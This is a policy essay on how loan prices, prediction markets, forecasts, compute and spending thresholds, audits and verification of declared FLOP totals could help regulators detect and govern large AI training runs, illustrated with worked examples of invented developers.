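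Lenders continue to get information after a loan is signed, through its covenants. In one common covenant, the borrower promises to keep its income above a set multiple of its debt payments. Suppose a data centre company collects $600 million a year in rent, owes its lender $450 million a year and has promised to keep the ratio above 1.2. The ratio starts at 1.33, and the company breaches the covenant if rent falls to $540 million. The lender then learns of trouble while the company can still pay.

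This works less well for model developers. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), by lawyers at Sidley, warns that their revenue is volatile and their assets are hard to value, so a lender has to adapt its usual covenants. A lender could instead require the developer to keep a minimum amount of cash. Suppose a developer has $2 billion, must keep at least $800 million, and spends $150 million a month more than it earns. It will reach the limit in eight months. If a larger training run doubles that shortfall, the developer will reach the limit in four months. A lender that receives monthly cash reports would see the change almost at once.

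That is an early warning, but an ambiguous one, because the cash would fall just as fast if the developer lost a large customer. Also, only the lender and the borrower see it. Outsiders see at most the price of the debt, and only if the debt trades publicly.

A lender can also change the outcome it is trying to predict. It can hold back the next instalment, demand that shareholders put in more money, or make the borrower cut the project. If B's lender could stop the project while it was still worth $6 billion, the lender would lose 25% of the debt in the bad case, and its expected loss would fall from 7.5% to 2.5%. An outsider who saw the lower interest rate might conclude that B was a safer project, when the only difference was a stricter contract.

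### Whose risk the interest rate reflects

A guarantee can make the price of a loan depend very little on the project. Suppose B's parent company guarantees the whole debt, and the parent is also unable to pay in only 1 of every 200 cases where B goes badly. The creditor's expected loss falls from 7.5% to about 0.04%. The interest rate then reflects the parent's finances, and would hardly change if B's prospects got much worse. If the parent depends on the same AI boom and is unable to pay in 1 of every 10 bad cases, the expected loss is 0.75%, which is higher but still depends mostly on the parent.

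Collateral has a similar effect. If the parent pledges $6 billion of unrelated assets that hold their value, B's creditor recovers everything even in the bad case. If the borrower pledges its chips, the loan price depends partly on how much used chips will sell for.

The debts that finance AI vary in how much information they provide about a particular project, as Joshua and Fishlow (2025) show in *Credit fuels the AI boom — and fears of a bubble*. Large technology companies have paid for data centres with ordinary corporate bonds, which provide almost no information about a project because the companies can repay them from their existing businesses. Commercial mortgage-backed securities are tied much more closely to a project because they depend on the payments that a particular complex generates. JPMorgan put the amount of these securities backed by AI infrastructure at $15.6 billion in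 August 2025, already 30% above the total for all of 2024.

Even those securities are only indirectly tied to a training run. The payments are mostly rent, and a tenant owes the same rent whether it trains a frontier model, serves customers or leaves the chips idle. In the Big Sky deal, Broadcom guaranteed most of a $35 billion debt for chips that Anthropic rents, so a bondholder would study Broadcom's finances before Anthropic's.

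Lenders also have little experience to draw on. Ruth Yang of the rating agency S&P told Joshua and Fishlow that data centre deals run for 20 to 30 years, while nobody knows what the technology will look like in five. S&P assesses future cash flows conservatively because it has no history to go by. A high interest rate on such a deal may therefore reflect general uncertainty more than any fault in the project.

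### Credit spreads as a warning of trouble

The credit spread, the extra interest above a safe rate, includes more than expected loss. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010) measured how much more in *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, using American records from 1866 to 2008, some of them from old issues of a financial newspaper. For bonds of nonfinancial companies, they calculated the share of the market's total face value that fell into distress each year.

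Giesecke and colleagues found that an average of 1.5% of corporate bonds defaulted each year. If creditors lost half of what they were owed in those cases, the expected loss was 0.75% a year. The average spread was 1.53 percentage points, so someone who treated all of it as expected loss would have inferred a default rate of about 3%, double the real one. Giesecke and colleagues think much of the spread beyond the expected loss pays investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

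High credit spreads in one year also did not predict defaults in the next, and spreads barely responded to defaults that had already happened. In the journal version of *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, share returns, share price volatility and changes in economic output all strongly predicted default rates, while credit spreads still did not. Share prices may predict defaults better because a change in a company's value affects shareholders long before it affects creditors.

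The study tested the whole market year by year, so it leaves open whether one company's spread rises before that company gets into trouble. Its results are still discouraging for anyone who wants to use spreads during an investment boom. The worst defaults in the data followed the railway boom of the 1860s, when companies borrowed heavily to build a new technology. Bonds making up 36% of the market's face value defaulted between 1873 and 1875, compared with 13% in the worst three years of the Great Depression.

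Even with better data, a regulator also could not use the spread alone to tell frequent small losses from rare total ones. A 10% chance of losing 12.5% of a loan has the same expected loss as a 1.25% chance of losing all of it, but a regulator would probably want to know which risk a project carries.

### How bets inside companies have done

The evidence for bets is better, though most of it comes from subjects other than AI. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets that Google, Ford and a basic-materials company set up for their employees. The stakes were small. Google gave traders an artificial currency that they could exchange for raffle tickets, with about $10,000 in prizes each quarter, and the basic-materials company offered only publicity for its best traders.

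Ford employees forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models in a prediction market, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market's prices with the company's official expert forecasts from the same time. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower, so a typical error was about 13% smaller. With only 13 weeks of data, a difference that large would arise by luck about one time in ten. The markets at the other two companies were also more accurate than the experts, but those experts were only choosing ranges for the contracts, so they may not have tried as hard.

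Google's betting markets are the most relevant to training runs, because many were bets on whether a project would meet a deadline or quality target. Their odds were too optimistic at first, but the bias disappeared by the end of the sample as experienced traders learned to bet against it. In one case, Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project. A manager told a company-wide meeting that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh" and joked about the lack of brown-nosing. Google changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

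In Google's betting markets on its own projects, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades on it. They tended to bet on success, and on average they broke even. The more profitable traders were long-serving engineers at headquarters who knew the company well but had no stake in the project. An employee who knew a training run's exact FLOP total could certainly profit from a bet on that total, but whether a run will finish on time is harder to predict, and the people running it may predict it poorly.

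Google also kept some projects out of its markets because they were too secret for the whole staff to discuss. More than 60% of its quarterly goals had a market, but a new frontier model might well have been among the goals without one. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* is less favourable, describing the record of company markets as mixed at Google and many other firms.

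### Forecasts of what training runs will cost

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI spending, at least several years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Those who forecast low costs argued that spending had been stuck at around $10 million for some years, that a shortage of text would hold back larger models, and that cheaper computation would offset any growth.

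A later forecast was closer. For Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which opened in June 2023, the median for the first year to be settled was $127.7 million, and half of the forecast probability lay between $60 million and $214 million. The actual figure was $178 million. Forecasters on Metaculus usually compete for points, so these were not strictly bets, and the site lists only 25 forecasters on the question. The question's scale also stopped at $1 billion, so a $1.1 billion run and a $20 billion run would have counted as the same result. Loan terms miss project C in a similar way.

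The tournament's other questions suggest that the low forecasts of cost were not due to chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 questions have since been settled. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the formula either.

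More recent short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate a year later. An official who wants to know how large next year's runs will be could reasonably consult such forecasts, but should first check whether they add any information beyond the trend in past runs.

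### Bets on the size of training runs

Unlike a loan price, a bet can be directly about FLOP. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance that someone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that by December 2025 their consensus was 81% for an American organisation and 55% for one elsewhere.

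The settlement rules make those figures less informative than they look. Only a published model counts, so if a company finished a run of 10^27 FLOP in April 2027 but used the model only internally until July, the answer would still be no. The organisers rely on the developer's statement if there is one, and otherwise on an estimate from Epoch AI, even one that Epoch AI labels speculative. A forecaster therefore has to predict what a developer will report or what Epoch AI will estimate, and either can differ from the true total.

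One forecast that might have helped to enforce a reporting rule also depended on that rule. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would find that some model had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report such runs, so the forecast was never tested. On the same day, Metaculus settled *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) as yes. In that question, 31 forecasters had given an 88.5% chance that the order would be revoked or materially amended before November 2028.

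Private bets have the same wording problem. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven AI milestones would arrive by 2026, with a second version for 2030. One milestone was a single training run that used more than 10^30 FLOP or $1 billion of computation. They specified how to estimate the FLOP, which three cloud companies' prices to compare, how to allow for falling prices, and how to correct for inflation.

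Even so, the compute half of that condition was far harder to meet than the dollar half. At the earlier price of $139 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $1.4 trillion, so only the dollar half mattered in practice. Barnett and Besiroglu each honourably conceded in 2023, years before either deadline, but their concessions did not reveal what any training run had cost.

Prediction markets can avoid some of these problems by offering many contracts at once. Manifold, a site where people mostly trade with play money, has had a market that divided the possible size of a training run into ranges. Traders put about 64% of the probability below 10^26 FLOP and about 35% above 3 × 10^26. A regulator can learn much more from this than from a single yes-or-no price, because it shows how likely traders think a very large run is. But the ranges omitted 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, just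 above the American states' cutoff, and only about five people had traded.

### Thin trading and open entry

Anyone can usually join a public betting market, and its price can change within minutes of a leak, whereas a bank's loan terms may stay fixed for years after it signs. But the market price is useful only if people are trading. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* showed a 55% chance of a publicly reported run costing more than $1 billion by the end of 2026. It had no traders, so the 55% was the market's opening price.

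Real-money markets attract more interest, but mostly on other subjects. DeFi Rate counted about $1.95 million of trading across two venues in the November 2026 markets on which company's model would lead a public ranking. That question is popular because it settles every month from a published table. A less popular contract, Struct's *Anthropic valued higher than OpenAI in 2026?*, had $24,558 of trading among 171 traders, with $6,671 available to trade against. The lenders in Big Sky committed more than a million times as much as those traders had exchanged, so they had much more reason to check the facts.

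A few thousand dollars could probably move a price like that a lot. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that attempts to push prices in public markets have tended to attract other traders, who profit by betting the other way. This protection only works if informed people notice the attempt. A developer that wanted to hide a large run could buy "no" contracts cheaply in a market nobody else was watching.

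Open entry also means that nobody knows whose trades set a price. In the comments on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, which includes a contract on a run above 5 × 10^27 FLOP, one participant claimed to be three Claude agents trading on the site. They had created a market on when Anthropic would release its next model.

The same page shows how much can depend on the person who settles the bets. Its creator had to keep publishing clarifications through the year, and settled a contract about free access to an older OpenAI model after misreading their own account type. One trader argued for cancelling the contract, but the creator refused. Such rulings are a nuisance when the bets use play money, but each would become a dispute about the law if a regulator relied on the price.

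Long-dated bets also lock up the stake. The 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer required the other side to risk $3 to win $1. A commenter objected that a 33% gain after eight years, which is about 3.6% a year, was less than an ordinary share fund would return. People who think an event fairly likely may decline to bet on it for that reason alone, leaving the price too low.

### Harm to people outside the deal

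Neither price includes the damage a model might do to outsiders. Suppose C also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, as in the insurance example. If the disaster would leave the project worthless, the creditor's expected loss rises from 1.25% to about 1.35%, and the price of the bet on $8 billion falls from 0.900 to 0.899. If the victims can't recover anything from the developer and the project keeps its value, neither figure changes.

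A bet on the disaster itself might work for a moderate accident. Several people pointed out to Barnett and Besiroglu that payment is a problem for the worst outcomes, because a winner who is dead or living through a catastrophe has little use for money. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in their bet on whether the world would end by 2030. Caplan, who doubted it would, paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world survives. The bet is therefore also a loan, and its price depends partly on whether Yudkowsky will be able to repay.

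## Combining the signals, checking the reports and revising the rule

A jump in a loan's price or in betting odds can prompt an official to ask questions, but compute, revenue and research spending make better legal triggers because a developer can calculate them itself and so work out its legal duties. Most current rules and proposals join two or more of these tests with "and" or "or", and the choice between the two can matter more than where the thresholds are set.

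### Four developers under the real rules

The four developers in this table are invented, and all their models are general-purpose and on sale in Europe and the United States. C is a bank with plenty of revenue, but none of it comes from AI.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (FLOP) | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| AI revenue per year | $40 billion | None | None | $0.1 billion |
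| AI research spending per year | $15 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| **Does the rule cover it?** | | | | |
| EU: over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, lower tier: over 10^26 | No | Yes | No | No |
| California, upper tier: over 10^26 and over $500 million in revenue | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework: over 10^25, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
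| Over $1 billion in AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over 10^26 or over $1 billion in AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Of the four companies, an authority would probably most want to hear from A, which has by far the largest AI business, and B, which has the largest training run. California's upper tier misses both, because A falls below the compute threshold and B falls below the revenue threshold. Legislators intended the revenue threshold to exempt start-ups like B.

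B does fall into California's lower tier, so it must publish a model report and report incidents. But the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). B could apparently ignore these duties without risking that fine.

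Anthropic's framework uses both "and" and "or" to combine its tests. The "and" excludes software companies that earn $500 million from products built on other people's models and have no large runs to report. B fails both of the financial tests joined by "or", because it has no sales and its research budget is $200 million too small. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the duties, which are heavy: a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. Exempting C and D from that work is easy to defend, but exempting B is much harder to justify.

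The last rule in the table catches both A and B. But it would also catch some companies with nothing to report, because a company can spend $1 billion on AI research without training anything large.

Suppose a compute test picks out 70% of the projects that matter and 10% of the rest, while a spending test picks out 80% and 20%. If the tests err independently, a rule that requires both catches 56% of the projects that matter and 2% of the rest. A rule that requires either one catches 94% and 28%. In practice, large budgets and large runs tend to go together, which narrows the difference between the two rules. But compared with using one test alone, also requiring a second can only increase the number of missed projects, and accepting a second as an alternative can only increase the number of needless reports.

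### A short notice, then a full report

Covering some companies unnecessarily matters less if the first requirement takes little work to meet. A rule could therefore have two steps. Any company that spends more than, say, $250 million a year on AI development would file a short notice about its planned runs. It would have to file a full report only if a run will exceed 10^26 FLOP, or if tests show that one of its models is about as capable as the best available.

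All four developers would file the notice. B would then have to file a full report because of its compute, and A would have to file one if its model did well enough in the tests. C and D would have nothing more to do unless their models turned out to be surprisingly good.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggest that developers notify the authority when they commit their chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training. The notice would cover what a developer can describe by then: the cluster, the share of the chips' top speed it expects to achieve, its method of estimating total compute, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the expected finishing date. An authority could also ask the developer to predict how the finished model will score on certain tests, since a bad prediction would suggest that the developer doesn't understand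 what it is building.

The costs depend on how many companies reach each step. Suppose 60 companies exceed the spending threshold. Of these, 25 train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and five of the 25 train one above 10^26 FLOP. Testers examine the other 20 companies' models and find five that match the frontier.

| Step | Companies | Cost per company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 60 | $50,000 | $3 million |
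| Ability tests | 20 | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Full report | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |

The total is $57 million. Requiring full reports from all 25 companies above 10^25 would cost $125 million. Requiring them only above 10^26 would cost $25 million but miss five of the ten frontier developers. Finding those five through notices and tests costs $7 million, and the five extra reports cost another $25 million. The authority also needs staff to read the notices. If companies file every quarter and an official spends two days on each notice, two full-time staff could handle all 60.

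Spending alone is not a good enough trigger for the notice, because a company far below the spending threshold could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. The notice should therefore also be due for any run above 10^25 FLOP, whatever the company spends. A small company that distils someone else's model with less computation than that would still fall below both thresholds.

The tests have weaknesses too. They come late, so A's full report would arrive after most of the training, though the authority would already know about the run from the notice. Erben and colleagues add that scores depend on how testers phrase their questions, that a poor score doesn't prove an ability is absent, and that the model a developer submits may differ from the one it releases. Repeating a few tests on the released version would catch some substitutions.

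Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside audits of frontier companies, suggest two refinements that would fit this design. Officials with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly, which would help C if its model did little beyond bank paperwork. A rule could also have several triggers, any one of which would be enough, so that a specialised model with a dangerous ability in biology would be covered even if its general scores were poor. Similarly, Anthropic's framework would eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, according to The Decoder.

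### Checking a declared total

A developer can avoid a full report by declaring too low a number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that EU and US compute rules relied on self-reported figures and that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to verify them. Officials can still compare a declaration with other evidence.

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American states' cutoff. It says it used 30,000 chips for 87 days, or about 62.5 million chip-hours, and that each chip averaged 40% of its top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. For the table, suppose also that each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and costs $2 an hour.

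| Evidence | What it should show | What would contradict the declaration | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chip records | 62.5 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed | More hours at the same speed, or a higher speed | Whether the records are complete |
| Cloud company's bills | 62.5 million chip-hours | Many more hours on the same cluster | Use of the developer's own chips or another cloud company's |
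| Electricity meter | About 88 million kilowatt-hours | A much higher reading | Whether the chips were training a model |
| Audited spending | At least $125 million on computing | A total too small to pay for the run | How the company divided a larger total |

If the cloud company billed for 100 million chip-hours, the run would come to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of top speed. The developer could reply that it achieved only 25%, which would bring the total back to the declared 9 × 10^25. That is believable, because 25% is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. The bill alone would justify demanding the speed logs, but it wouldn't show whether the declared total is right. If the bill were for more than 125 million chip-hours, the declared total would require a speed below 20%, and the developer would need a strong explanation.

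Audited spending is a good check on small developers' compute declarations but a poor one for large developers. If D had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the 2 × 10^25 it declared, the run would have cost about $278 million of its $300 million research budget, leaving almost nothing for salaries. Its accounts therefore support its declaration. The same run would cost less than 2% of A's research budget, so A's accounts could not reveal a false declaration.

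Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the hardware-based and design-based totals as evidence of non-compliance. That seems far too lenient, since the European and American cutoffs themselves differ by a factor of ten. The two methods differ by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, so even a twofold or threefold gap deserves an explanation.

They also suggest estimating a model's training computation from its test results. This needs no confidential information, but it would have failed badly in 2026. If most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed, an official using this method might have accused Anthropic of under-reporting when it had only become more efficient.

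Fraud is the more serious difficulty, because a developer that supplies all the documents can make them agree. Cloud bills are useful because they come from another company, which would have to join in the deception. That protection disappears when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google.

A meter built into the chip would be harder to fool, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so the meters would not be common before the early 2030s. Current chips have counters that record operations, but chipmakers designed these for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can tamper with them.

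### Finding runs that nobody declared

If a developer doesn't declare a run, an authority has no reported total to check and has to start from the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters from public announcements, reports by chip sellers, energy use and, as a last resort, satellite images. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days. A map of clusters can therefore show which companies could finish a large run quickly, but not which of them have done so.

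Cloud companies know more about how customers use their chips. They could verify the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and add up each customer's chip-hours. But suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining at one cloud company and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at another. The total exceeds the 10^26 cutoff, yet neither company sees a run of that size. Under one proposal Ansari describes, cloud companies would give a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of the cutoff, without looking at the customer's data or code. If that fraction were a quarter, both companies would report this customer, and an official could add the two figures.

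Software can also help to recognise training from patterns of power and network use. It was 95% accurate in tests with cooperative users, but even that accuracy can produce many false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 large jobs are training runs and the software is equally accurate on both kinds of job, it will find 190 of the training runs and wrongly flag 490 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

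The EU's ability to do any of this is limited because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate or cloud companies to help voluntarily.

Employees may be the best source. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's protection is narrower than it looks. The bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would know the FLOP total but might not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. The state's November 2026 report recommends covering contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

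### Outside auditors

An independent auditor can examine records that a developer would never publish. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from January 2028, but only for developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. None of the four invented developers would need one. A yearly audit also gives little warning, because an auditor who visits in January may be looking at a run that began the previous February.

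California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws signed in September 2026 require people who audit compliance with state AI law to register, and create a voluntary state credential for independent verification organisations. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but Governor Newsom has since ordered agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

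The November report's proposals, which need legislation, would go further. They include independent testing and verification through all stages of training, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed organisations would do this work and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. An auditor present during training could track the FLOP total as it grows instead of reconstructing it a year later.

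Auditors paid by the company they examine have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. According to CalMatters, the November report suggests that state officials could assign the work instead. Brundage and colleagues list other options, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence about how well they work. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

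How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and lets them rely less on the company's word. An auditor can rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So for some years, an audited FLOP total will depend partly on trust in the developer.

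There are also very few AI auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety, including 21 to 50 at METR. More people have the skills to add up chip-hours than to test a model for deception, so financial auditors could probably do much of the compute checking.

### Publishing how companies divide their computing

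In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish accounts of all their computing, perhaps every two weeks. The accounts are meant to make it possible to verify that a company has moved computing away from making its models more capable, but they would also help to check training runs.

A company would first log every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or process responsible. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. The published account would give each purpose's share of computing, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. An outside auditor would then verify the account. In one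 example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle.

An auditor could not identify an individual run from the published shares. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If A spends $12 billion a year on computing at $3 per chip-hour, it buys about 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the usual useful speed, so a 6% error would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly six times A's largest run. The job log is much more useful for a reporting rule, because an auditor could add up all the entries for one model and compare the sum with the declared total.

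Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the accounts in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or another channel where companies face real liability for false figures. The first step would not cover A and B, because SB 53 requires a framework only from developers in its upper tier.

California's November report recommends a narrower requirement, that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, meaning the work their models do in building other models. This would show how far AI research is automated, which a FLOP total for one model can't, but a company could launch a huge conventional training run without changing the figure much.

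Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want companies to publish more about automated research. They think the commercial and geopolitical risks of doing so are manageable, but they oppose a legal duty to publish it and would limit public disclosure mandates to risk management. Voluntary publication can start sooner and avoids disputes over definitions, but the companies with the most to hide, which are largely the reason for having a reporting rule, can decline.

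### Who may move the line

Any of these cutoffs will need revision. The bodies that could do it differ in what they can change and who can stop them.

| Who | What they can change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (in force) | The FLOP cutoff, in either direction | The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change |
| California legislature (in force) | Anything in the act | Needs a new law; the Department of Technology only advises |
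| California's attorney general (struck from SB 53) | Which developers the act covers | Would have had to issue a regulation |
| California's Government Operations Agency (vetoed SB 1047) | The FLOP cutoffs, but not the dollar amounts | Would have had to issue a regulation |
| Under Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act, pending) | The compute and dollar thresholds | Upwards only |

The Commission can change the cutoff without reopening the AI Act by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for the adjustment, so the Commission has to decide when the cutoff is out of date.

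California is slower. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Suppose it recommends a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, the legislature passes a bill that September and the change takes effect in January 2028. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, the middle estimate given earlier, the cutoff would by then have to be about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to cover models of the same ability.

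The attorney general could have moved faster under the version of SB 53 that legislators narrowed. A decent argument against that power was that the attorney general also enforces the act, so one elected official would have chosen which companies to cover and then sued them. Giving the power to a technical agency, as SB 1047 would have done, avoids this conflict. Under AGORA's text of that bill, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one, so there would still have been a definition if the agency did nothing.

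Review periods matter because training compute has grown so fast. Erben and colleagues calculate that a cutoff reviewed every six months has to allow for a doubling in the size of the largest runs. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a cutoff reviewed every two years, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act permits, would have to allow for 16- to 25-fold growth.

A cutoff that moves automatically avoids the wait, but developers can manipulate it. Suppose the law sets the cutoff at a tenth of the largest known run. If B publishes its total of 2 × 10^26, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25, which covers A, B and C but not D, whose total equals the cutoff. If B doesn't publish, the largest known run is A's, and the cutoff falls to 6 × 10^24, which covers all four. If another company announces a run of 10^27, the cutoff rises to 10^26, and only B of the four remains covered. Erben and colleagues reject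 this approach partly because developers can manipulate it, and prefer a permanent expert body that continuously reviews the cutoff.

They would lower a cutoff only as a last resort, because a lower one could bring in many old models, and they would rather deal with the spread of existing abilities in other ways. This makes sense if the rule is meant to find the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. A rule could avoid most of the old models by applying the lower cutoff only to runs that begin after the change.

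Developers also need notice before the cutoff changes. A typical run takes two to six months, and a company that planned one under the old cutoff could become covered halfway through. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding projected range for future cutoffs. A legislature could go further and fix the range in the statute, for example by letting an agency choose any cutoff between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP with six months' notice. The agency could then raise or lower the cutoff in response to new evidence, within limits set by elected politicians.

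### A classified test in place of a cutoff

President Trump's order of June 2026 uses the National Security Agency's classified cyber tests instead of a compute cutoff. The agency can make its standard stricter or looser at any time without a public procedure.

This kind of test could identify A's model, which the American states' cutoff misses. It could also miss B's model, despite the larger training run, if it were excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail it. But secrecy also means a developer can't tell in advance whether the order will cover its model, and outsiders can't judge whether the agency has set a sensible threshold or applied it evenly.

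Those faults would be serious in a compulsory rule, but they harm developers less here because taking part is voluntary. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the order as a narrower version of one that Trump abruptly pulled in May.

The government also has compulsory powers. Cravath reports that later in June the government cited national security and directed Anthropic to stop giving foreign governments, companies and individuals access to two models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic restricted access on 12 June, days after releasing Fable to the public, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.
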